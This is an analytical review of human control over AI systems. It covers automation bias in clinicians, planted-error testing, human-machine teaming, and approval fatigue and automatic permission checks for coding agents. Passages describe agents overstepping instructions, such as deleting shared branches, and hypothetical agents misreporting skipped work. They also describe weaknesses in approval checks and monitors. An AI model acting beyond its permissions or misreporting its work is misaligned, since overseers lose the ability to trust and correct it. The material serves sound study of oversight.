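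In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who relies on AI to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do next. They think this becomes unsafe when the hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need if the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to them and other critics, three of the Polish researchers described their own work as hypothesis-generating. The study justifies a proper trial, but it is too little evidence to show that AI makes experts lose their skills in three months.

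### Explanations and warnings

A common proposal is to have the system explain its reasoning so that the operator can spot flaws in it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

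The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Neither the bare diagnosis nor the list clearly improved accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors.

The study's figures give that conclusion little support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version in 30.4% of cases and the bare diagnosis in 30.6%. With the list of alternatives, they followed the wrong first choice in 80.0%. The AI's step-by-step answers were also right slightly more often, 80% of the time against 75% for the bare diagnosis. In cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, though this analysis leaves out the cases in which the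 AI's help made the most difference. The reasoning may well have improved decisions, but there is little sign that it protected radiologists from wrong answers, and the list seems to have made them more likely to follow one.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation probably helps the clerk most when it points to something she can check independently. For example, "The order record shows delivery on 3 May" is more useful than a fluent paragraph about the refund policy.

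Some direct evidence supports warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

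The interval is wide, and because the trial tested both aids together, either might account for most of the effect. The traffic light is also the kind of automatic alarm that Bainbridge recommended, so her question of who notices when the alarm is wrong applies here too. A green light on a bad recommendation could make a physician less likely to check it than if there were no light.

### Making people judge first

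People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. Asking the clerk to record her decision before she sees the agent's recommendation should therefore keep her judgement more independent. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this for people who oversee AI agents, and adds that it leaves a record for later analysis. The paper draws on earlier research and does not test the remedy.

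A randomised trial found no statistically significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who saw an AI's analysis first and those who gave their own answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs. The AI-first group scored 85%, and the group that answered first scored 82% after consulting the AI. The same clinicians had scored 75% with conventional resources alone. The trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points between the groups. On final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

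These results do not settle whether judging first protects people from the AI's errors. The AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians it was helping, or better, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. A test of the remedy needs cases where the AI is wrong, as in the Pakistani trial, but Everett and colleagues planted no errors.

They also found that the clinician's diagnoses can influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. If the retailer wants two separate opinions, its software should generate the agent's recommendation before receiving the clerk's answer, and hide that recommendation until she has answered.

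Judging first also takes effort, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. If the clerk had to write down a decision for each of 250 refunds an hour, she would soon be typing "approve" without looking. The method therefore suits large refunds, such as the £900 television, better than small ones, such as the kettle.

### Rotation and practice

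Mitchell and colleagues suggest preventing fatigue by moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Bainbridge's half-hour limit supports this. But if operators need 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for a process, as her observation about control rooms suggests, a half-hour rota replaces them just as they begin to understand it. Rotation therefore suits work in which each item can be checked independently, such as single refunds. When an agent works on one task for several hours, the incoming operator should overlap with the outgoing one.

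The obvious remedy for fading skills is practice without the system. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where manual control would be impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule sessions with the AI off and to track performance separately with and without it.

The colonoscopy studies support this less than one might expect. After they began using AI, the Polish endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations (648 of 1,382) without it, but their detection rate fell. At the centre where detection held up, half of the patients also had unaided examinations. Either practice alone is not enough, or the Polish decline had little to do with lost skill. If complacency was the cause, the doctors may have needed feedback on what they had missed more than additional unaided cases.

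Practicing on real cases without the system can also deprive the people affected of its benefits. Simulators avoid this problem, but Bainbridge noted that they cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. She wanted simulator training to teach general problem-solving strategies, because drilled responses would cover only the foreseen faults.

### Planted errors

If attention fades because failures are rare, an organisation can give overseers more errors to find. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who repeatedly misses them could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

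Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. Distrust can also harm performance. She cited a study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with computer help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

The two positions are compatible if the errors are only test items. The retailer can insert a false refund into the clerk's list and block its payment, which leaves the agent as reliable as before. The retailer should also tell the clerk that it does this. Suppose the agent gets one refund wrong in every 2,000, and the retailer plants ten more errors among them. The clerk's list will then contain eleven errors instead of one, and unless she knows that ten were planted, she will think the agent is far less reliable than it is.

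Workers may still resent being tested with planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to rate employees. Like simulators, planted errors also resemble only the failures that somebody has thought of, so a clerk who catches every planted duplicate payment may still miss a product recall.

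## Human-machine teaming as a form of control

Tsamados and colleagues see human-machine teaming as a form of control that does more than correct mistakes. They argue that it suits foundation models better than supervision does, but admit that hardly anyone has tested it outside a laboratory.

### What counts as a team

Tsamados and colleagues complain that writers use "teaming" for almost any contact between a person and a machine. They reserve the word for arrangements in which roles and tasks change during the work and the members produce the result together. They also require the machine to have enough autonomy to adapt what it does.

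A rule that sends every refund above £100 to the clerk does not create a team in this sense, because the retailer fixed the division of work beforehand. Suppose instead that a kettle recall begins one morning. The agent pays the simple claims and passes those without a receipt to the clerk. After deciding some of them, she notices that customers without a receipt can usually read out the batch number under the kettle. She tells the agent to ask for it and to return only the claims where the number does not match. By noon the agent is deciding claims that she would have decided an hour earlier. She is now phoning customers whose kettles caught fire, which nobody had assigned to either of them.

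Other definitions include a social element. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review, describes teaming as the most interdependent kind of collaboration, combined with social bonding. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions*, likewise treat the social side of human teams as central to teams that include machines. The strict definition requires no bond, which is an advantage when the subject is control, because being fond of the agent does not give a clerk more power over it.

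Most research on teaming concerns performance. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that control is not central to this research, so they are borrowing an idea developed for another purpose.

### Positive control

Tsamados and colleagues hope teaming will provide *positive control*, in which a person helps shape the system's behaviour throughout the task. In the recall, the clerk's instruction about batch numbers changes how the agent treats every later claim, including hundreds she never sees. If she had been a supervisor instead, she might have overturned the same wrong refusals one at a time.

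One test of positive control is whether the agent would have acted differently if the person had decided differently. A clerk who sends the agent encouraging messages all morning takes part in the work, but she has not controlled the claims if their outcomes would have been the same without her.

This kind of influence also spreads mistakes. If the clerk's list of batch numbers leaves out one faulty batch, the agent will refuse every customer who owns a kettle from it. So she still needs to be able to notice the error and stop the refusals, which is the corrective, or negative, control that supervision provides.

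### The case against relying on supervision

Tsamados and colleagues' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A supervisor controls a system only if she can monitor it, interpret what it does and correct it in time.
2. Systems built on foundation models often prevent her from doing so.
3. The same systems depend on people to prompt them, check their outputs and try again.
4. Control should therefore come from organising this joint work well, because people already take part in it.

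The first premise follows from what supervision is. Tsamados and colleagues (2024) give five reasons for the second, some of which hold up better today than others.

Some agents built on foundation models process data at a speed and scale that people cannot follow. If an agent handles 400 claims an hour, for example, the clerk has nine seconds for each. Many personal agents are easier to follow. The busiest agent in the train-refund simulation sent only about 12 messages a day. The passenger could have read them all, but she lost control because she had left. Where speed does prevent supervision, it also counts against teaming, because nine seconds is too short for the clerk to collaborate with the agent on a claim.

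The models are also poor at recognising what they cannot do and telling the operator. In 2024 researchers were still working on the more modest goal of getting a system to recognise a situation it could not handle. A supervisor can get some warning from outside the system, as the physicians did from the traffic-light signals that other language models produced, provided that those models do not make the same mistakes as the system.

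A third difficulty is unpredictable output. If the clerk does not know what the system normally does, she cannot easily spot abnormal behaviour, and the retailer cannot list in advance every occasion on which she should step in. Tsamados and colleagues attributed this unpredictability partly to the models' lack of symbolic reasoning and of a causal model of the world. They also wrote that foundation models lacked planning abilities, which no longer fits well, since the agents in the simulation pursued a refund through several organisations for two weeks. But better planning has not made the agents easier to predict, and few passengers would have expected a claim for a train ticket to produce dozens of messages to a member of parliament.

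Tsamados and colleagues doubt that any interface can convey the model's state, its uncertainty about each output and the relevant context without overwhelming the operator, because the path from input to output runs through billions of parameters. Most supervisors don't need that much information. A manager can judge an employee's refund decision from the order record and the policy without knowing what happened in the employee's brain. Supervision is harder for long tasks, where one harmful sentence may be buried in two weeks of messages that are otherwise only annoying.

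The remaining worry for Tsamados and colleagues is the operator's sense of agency, her feeling that she is producing the outcome. They cite research in which more automation was associated with a weaker sense of control, weaker brain responses to errors and less moral engagement with the result. An operator in this state may have a working stop button but not feel strongly that the decision to press it is hers. Tsamados and colleagues said it was too early to tell how far foundation models would add to the problem. The worry remains plausible, but they have less direct evidence for it than for the others.

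### Whether autonomous agents still depend on people

The third premise has weakened most since 2024. It still describes the copywriter and her chatbot well, but an agent can now work for days without further instructions, as the agents in the train-refund simulation did.

Those agents still needed the passenger, though less often and for different things, such as passing the bank's identity checks or judging what was private. Her authority and her knowledge of what she would accept mattered perhaps five times in the fortnight, and the agents could not replace them by working harder.

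The copywriter has to take part to get any output, so using the tool involves some positive control. The agent, however, will carry on if the passenger walks away, so someone has to deliberately arrange for people to shape its behaviour throughout a task. This may go against the wishes of a user who bought the agent to avoid that work.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise that teaming suffers less than supervision from the same defects. An agent that cannot report its limits and behaves unpredictably is hard to supervise, but it is also hard to work with. Tsamados and colleagues accept much of this, describing a shared understanding of the task as arguably the hardest thing to achieve with foundation models. They also accept that supervision could become the main approach again if developers moved to more predictable and explainable systems. So the failures of supervision are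 a reason to try teaming, but the case for it depends on whether people and agents can work together well enough.

### One recall, four requirements

Tsamados and colleagues adapt four requirements for this from research on cooperative AI by Dafoe and others. The kettle recall needs all of them.

*Shared representations* come first. Before the agent opens a claim, it and the clerk need a compatible understanding of which kettles the recall covers, what the agent and the clerk can each do, and who decides what. The clerk has to know that the agent misreads batch numbers in blurred photographs, and the agent's instructions have to include the rule that she decides every claim involving an injury. The clerk can then notice behaviour that doesn't fit this shared understanding, such as the agent refunding toasters, without knowing how language models work.

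The work then depends on *communication* in both directions. At eleven the agent reports that it cannot read a third of the photographs, and the clerk takes over those claims. At noon she tells it that she will be on the phone for half an hour, so it holds difficult claims until she returns. Tsamados and colleagues want this exchange to include people's states, such as tiredness and emotion. Few refund systems could detect that a clerk is exhausted, so in practice she would have to report it herself, perhaps to an employer who also decides her pay.

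*Commitment* means locking in a course of action so that others can rely on it. The legal department needs until three o'clock to decide whether a missing receipt justifies a refusal, so the clerk tells the agent to hold all refusals until then. If one goes out at two, she knows the agent has malfunctioned or somebody has tampered with it. But when a language model replies "I will hold all refusals", that reply is only text, and a later step may still send one. The clerk can rely on the commitment when the retailer also blocks the tool that sends refusals.

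By the fourth recall, the clerk and the agent may have developed *conventions*, such as putting batch numbers first, sending injury reports straight to her, and treating nothing as final until the lawyers have replied. These conventions shorten communication and make it easier to intervene in time. Tsamados and colleagues suggest that a team could also turn recurring situations into automatic limits on the agent, building a moral operational design domain from experience. The clerk will remember the conventions, but the agent will follow them only if the retailer stores them where it can access them. An update from the supplier may also change how the agent applies them.

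They also expect experienced teams to be less prone to excessive trust. This is in tension with their observation that operators trust a system more the longer it has performed well. After four smooth recalls, the clerk might have learned where the agent goes wrong, or she might have stopped looking. A convention that she always rechecks ten claims by hand would make the first outcome more likely.

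### Observability, predictability and directability

Designers of human-machine teams also ask whether the machine's behaviour is observable, predictable and directable. These properties are easy to confuse because a good system has all three, but a system can have one without the others. For example, staff may be able to see that an agent is about to refuse customers who have lost their receipts, even if they could not have predicted it and cannot stop it.

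| Property | What the clerk can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | See that the agent is refusing these claims | She may have no way to stop it |
| Predictability | Know beforehand that it will refuse them | The refusals go out exactly as she expected |
| Directability | Make the agent hold or reverse them | She may not realise that she needs to |

Supervision relies mainly on seeing and directing, while a team depends more on prediction, because the clerk cannot plan her own work around a partner whose next step she cannot predict.

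Of the four requirements, communication helps the clerk observe the agent, while shared representations, commitments and conventions help her predict it. None guarantees that she can redirect it. Tsamados and colleagues quote another definition of teaming, by Madni and Madni, which requires that a person be able to intervene at different levels, revise goals and add or remove constraints. A checklist for control based on the four requirements should include that ability, because a team could meet all four even if the clerk could not stop a single refusal.

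### Seventy-six studies and no field trial

O'Neill, Schelble and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, reviewed 76 empirical studies of people working with autonomous software agents. Every study used a simulation, and 57 of them concerned military or emergency tasks. Eighteen used the same drone exercise, in which a pilot, a navigator and a photographer have to photograph a series of points on a map. In some experiments, a hidden person played the part of the machine.

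The review's threshold for a team was also lower than the strict definition. An agent qualified if it reached level 5 on the ten-level automation scale, had its own role and worked interdependently with a person towards a common goal. A clerk who approves refunds one by one could therefore count as part of a team in this research, even if nobody's role changed.

All-human teams almost always outperformed human-machine teams. The all-human teams sent more status updates and had to repeat fewer requests for information. The comparison was between types of teammate, so it does not show that human-machine teams would have done better under supervision. More reliable agents produced consistently better results, and practising together helped. Greater transparency sometimes improved performance and sometimes gave people more to process.

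O'Neill and colleagues finished collecting studies in 2020, before language models were widely used as agents. The studies mostly measured performance, workload, trust and awareness, but operational human control is also meant to keep a system's actions ethical and legal. For example, a study could rate the quality of a drone team's photographs without assessing whether the team should have taken them. Tsamados and colleagues conclude from the review that the field lacks clear variables for assessing ethical and legal compliance.

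Evidence about unexpected events is a bigger problem for the case for teaming. A 2026 review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reports that teams with artificial members had trouble coordinating when something unforeseen happened, partly because the agents did not anticipate what others needed. The teams also struggled to reorganise when new problems arose. Tsamados and colleagues prefer teaming largely because they consider supervision too rigid to reassign tasks in such situations. The review's finding comes from work on remotely piloted aircraft, and newer agents that accept instructions in ordinary language may adapt better, but this needs to be demonstrated.

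In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025 and found that research moved towards applied, higher-stakes settings after 2020. They reach a more encouraging conclusion, that people and AI work together best when people can form accurate expectations of the system and adjust how much they delegate in different phases of a task. This conclusion fits the strict definition well. However, they did not formally appraise the quality of each study, and they call for research that follows teams over time in real workplaces.

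### Combinations against the better of the two

A separate line of research is about whether a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

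Human-AI combinations performed much better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they performed worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). On the measures these experiments used, an organisation would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

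The average conceals a large difference between two situations. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research group's experiments, which used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
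|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes about them. For the retailer, a clerk may therefore start to reduce accuracy as agents improve. That would still not settle whether to keep the clerk, because somebody has to answer for decisions that need a moral or legal judgement, and these experiments measured things such as accuracy and quality.

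The kind of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss when people chose between fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something (0.19), although the gain by itself could be due to chance (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two was statistically significant. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

This analysis barely tests the strict version of teaming, though it is often cited as evidence against teaming. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to level 3 or 4 on the automation scale. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task. Their average result was positive (0.22), but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to support a conclusion. Even these experiments fixed the division in advance, so Tsamados and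 colleagues would not count them as teaming. The analysis also had to leave out tasks that neither party can do alone, such as a bank dispute that takes both an AI agent's patience and the customer's own voice.

Later work in medicine has found similar results. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone did about as well as, or better than, the clinicians it was helping. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a review of healthcare research in which AI commonly improved on clinicians' own performance, but clinicians and AI together rarely did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

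### Three ways to divide the patients

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on team design and control. In February 2021, they ran a simulated hospital triage experiment in which 21 people without medical training each played a physician during a pandemic. In each round, participants had to send 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds available.

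Each participant completed one round alone, then three rounds with a software agent in random order. In one, the agent gave information and advice and the participant decided. In another, the participant assigned some patients to the agent, which returned a patient if it had to offer less care than its rules recommended, or if several patients had similar priority. In the remaining round, the agent decided about all patients according to the participant's earlier instructions. The round in which the participant and agent divided the patients comes closest to the strict definition, because the division of work changed as beds filled up.

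It also produced the most decisions that complied with the ethical guidelines, significantly more than the round with advice, which produced more than working alone. When the agent decided everything, compliance did not differ significantly from that of participants working alone. The two arrangements in which people stayed involved also had the most surviving patients, according to the simulation's health model.

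Practice may have raised scores in the later rounds, because participants always worked alone first, but it cannot explain the differences between the three rounds with an agent. One expert, an experienced ambulance nurse, had judged every possible decision without knowing how many beds would be free, so a participant could lose marks for sensibly saving a bed for a sicker patient. The agent was a simple scoring formula, so it was far more predictable than a language model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for sharing work with a system whose rules are clear than with one whose next output is uncertain.

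Participants' ratings of how much control they had did not differ significantly between the arrangements, even though compliance did. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Still, a retailer should not measure its clerk's control by asking whether she feels in control.

### Who has the last word

If roles in a team can shift, the power to stop the work may also shift or disappear. Suppose the clerk is on the phone at three o'clock, when the hold on refusals expires. She assumes the agent will wait for her, but the retailer has set it to treat no response as approval. The agent sends forty refusals that nobody has decided to send, though both it and the clerk have kept to their roles.

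Humans and machines can work as a team while the human keeps the final say, as a pilot does with a co-pilot. An article in Communications of the ACM defends "co-pilot" as a name for AI assistants on the grounds that the pilot makes the critical decisions, oversees the co-pilot and can assign or withdraw the co-pilot's responsibilities.

The reply works, but it gives up part of the strict definition, because one role is now fixed and a pilot who oversees a co-pilot is a kind of supervisor. Tsamados and colleagues can probably accept this, since they reject only *exclusive* human supervision. The sensible arrangement for the recall is a mixture in which claims move freely between the clerk and the agent, but only the clerk or a named colleague has the authority to halt the agent and reassign its work. If no one responds, the refusals should stay on hold.

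Sharing work with an agent may also weaken people's sense of responsibility, and the agent cannot take on that responsibility for them. In the triage experiment, participants reported the lowest moral load in the round where the agent decided alone, and several said they felt less involved. Van den Bosch and colleagues also mention a study in which medical experts tended to distance themselves from an agent's decisions even though they had been told to stay critical.

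The same results suggest that handing all the work to the agent is more dangerous than sharing it. Participants who divided the patients with the agent did not report a significantly lower moral load than when they worked alone. A retailer can reduce the remaining risk by recording who held each claim at each stage and when it changed hands. The record would make it harder for the clerk or her manager to say later that the decision had been the agent's, though it would not make the clerk feel responsible.

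### "Teammate" and misplaced trust

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates. In an extract published in *Hitting the Books*, he argues that computers are very different from human teammates and are not legally or morally responsible participants. He worries that talk of teammates will mislead and disappoint users, and he prefers "tele-bots" for devices under human control.

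O'Neill and colleagues report contrary research, in which people tended to perform worse when they saw a system as a tool rather than a teammate. But they also describe a 1996 experiment by Nass and others that supports Shneiderman's concern. People whose results depended on working with a computer rated its information more highly and conformed to it more than other participants did, which is useful when the computer is right but dangerous when it is wrong.

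Dropping the word would therefore solve only part of the problem, because Nass's participants were responding to interdependence, which is essential to teaming under any name. Even if the retailer calls the agent a tool, the clerk may still defer to it after a morning of shared work. It still makes sense to avoid the word, since the strict definition works without it, and to regularly show the clerk where the agent has been wrong.

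### Reports from the agent about itself

In a team, the human relies more on the agent's reports about its own confidence, limits and progress than a supervisor would, because a supervisor watches the system. Yet one of Tsamados and colleagues' main complaints about foundation models is that they are bad at producing such reports. Good communication channels don't help if the agent reports that it has checked every batch number when it has skipped a hundred.

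Better reports would help, and Tsamados and colleagues cite a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aims to make systems communicate how likely they are to succeed. But the clerk would still need a way to check the reports' accuracy. To catch the skipped batch numbers, the software around the agent can keep its own log of each database search. She can then compare the number of searches with the number of claims in a few seconds, without asking the agent anything.

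Independent records of this kind bring back some of the monitoring that teaming was supposed to replace, but this is a reasonable trade-off. The clerk can let the agent's reports guide where she looks, as she would with a new colleague, as long as any payment or refusal that is hard to reverse depends on evidence the agent did not write.

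## Approving, interrupting and directing AI agents

People who use an AI agent can affect its work by setting permissions before it starts, approving single actions, interrupting a run, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. Most evidence about how they do this comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface.

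Suppose a developer at the retailer asks a coding agent to add a recall option to the refund software. The agent reads the code, edits several files, runs tests and may try to change the live database of orders.

| Point of control | What she sees | What she can change | What she can no longer undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions set beforehand | The task and the settings, but none of the agent's actions | Which tools, files and accounts the agent can use | Nothing yet, but a broad permission covers actions she may never see |
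| Approval of one action | The proposed command, often with little context | Whether that action happens | Anything she has already approved that has lasting effects |
| Interruption | The steps so far, if she is watching | What happens next | Lasting effects of the steps already taken |
| Question from the agent | The question and any options offered | The agent's choice on that point | Lasting effects of choices it did not ask about |
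| Review of results | The finished code, a summary and test results | Whether to keep, correct or discard the work | Effects outside the code, such as an email to a customer |

### From permissions to review

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode that sorts actions by the damage they could do. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files freely because this changes nothing. It can edit files inside the project because the developer can undo the edits with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go through a further check.

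Users can add their own rules, which may be much broader than they look. If the retailer's developer allows every Python script so that tests run without interruption, she has also allowed a script that deletes the order database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed almost any command.

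A request for approval shows a command but may not show its consequences. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anyone approving that command would have needed to know whose branches it would delete.

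Interrupting an agent is easier than redirecting it. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said that supplying the right context halfway through did not get the agent back on track. The developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

When the agent asks a question, the user does not have to notice the problem herself. In Anthropic's data, when Claude Code stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to clarify a vague request 13% of the time and to seek approval 11% of the time. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent will not ask about a choice it wrongly treats as obvious, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

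Reviewing results works well for code because a developer can test the code before release and discard it if it is bad. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 of the 998,481 actions in its sample. The estimate is rough because Claude itself classified the actions and could see little of the customers' wider systems.

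### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role each leaves to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without user involvement, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

At the lowest level, the user is called an "operator". The term usually has a broader meaning that could cover a person in any of the five roles.

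| Role | What the agent does | What the user can do | What the role demands of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Plan and direct the whole task | Time and enough skill to run the task |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside her | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over | Frequent communication and a good idea of what the agent does well |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over | Expertise, and being available when the agent asks |
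| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply passwords and accept or refuse what the agent proposes | Judging one decision without having followed the rest |
| Observer | Does everything | Read the logs and shut the agent down | Enough attention to recognise an emergency |

The approver's job is harder than it looks. It takes up less of her day than the collaborator's, but she has to reconstruct the situation each time the agent contacts her. Mitchell and colleagues criticize formal accounts of these changing roles for leaving out this mental work. An approver needs to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what the next action could cause. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping, and how an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

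The observer has only an emergency switch, which stops everything. During a recall she could not hold the refusals and let the payments through, as the clerk would want to do. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better case for using these agents in closed environments, or where human involvement would make the results worse.

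A user's preferred role may not fit the task. The passenger in the train-refund simulation wanted to do nothing and chose to be an observer, but the task required at least an approver because the bank's identity checks could not be completed without her.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to rate the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter governance at higher levels. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. To find the level, evaluators would run the agent without help and then add human involvement until it succeeded often enough. This test measures how much help the agent needs but doesn't measure the user's power to stop it.

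### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to one of Anthropic's two articles on the tool's automatic mode, and 97% according to the other.

Those rates alone do not show that anyone is careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which is better evidence because it shows that they do object to some things. This comparison is also imperfect, since a user may reject a harmless plan because she prefers another.

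Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

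Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The check caught 800 commands that the testers missed.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline fits approval fatigue, but even at the start they approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Some may never have read the requests carefully, or may not have recognised the danger. The testers also had less to lose than a developer working on her own company's code, so the experiment may understate how well people protect their own projects.

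Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to justify making the automatic check the default, which it did for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026. On his weblog, Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking users to confirm actions does not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that 11% of the harmful actions would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

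Data from real use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

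The automatic check also makes mistakes that a careful person would not. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up code as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

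Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Otherwise, the user controls the agent by setting permissions, interrupting it and reviewing the result.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In Anthropic's February 2026 data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

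Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate could rise for other reasons. Someone who approves every action can already stop the agent at each request. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input.

Not every interruption catches an error. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. The rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% therefore shows that experienced users remain involved, but not that they catch more of the agent's mistakes.

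The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so users usually have little time to lose track of the work. Even a developer who approves everything automatically may still look at it every minute. An unattended agent can do the most during the longest turns, and these have become longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

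People seem to be less involved in an AI agent's work when the task is harder. On Anthropic's public interface, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but a complex task also gives the agent more opportunities to go wrong.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Usage data can show that someone pressed a button, but not what they were thinking. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw their agents. All of them used agents at least weekly for professional work.

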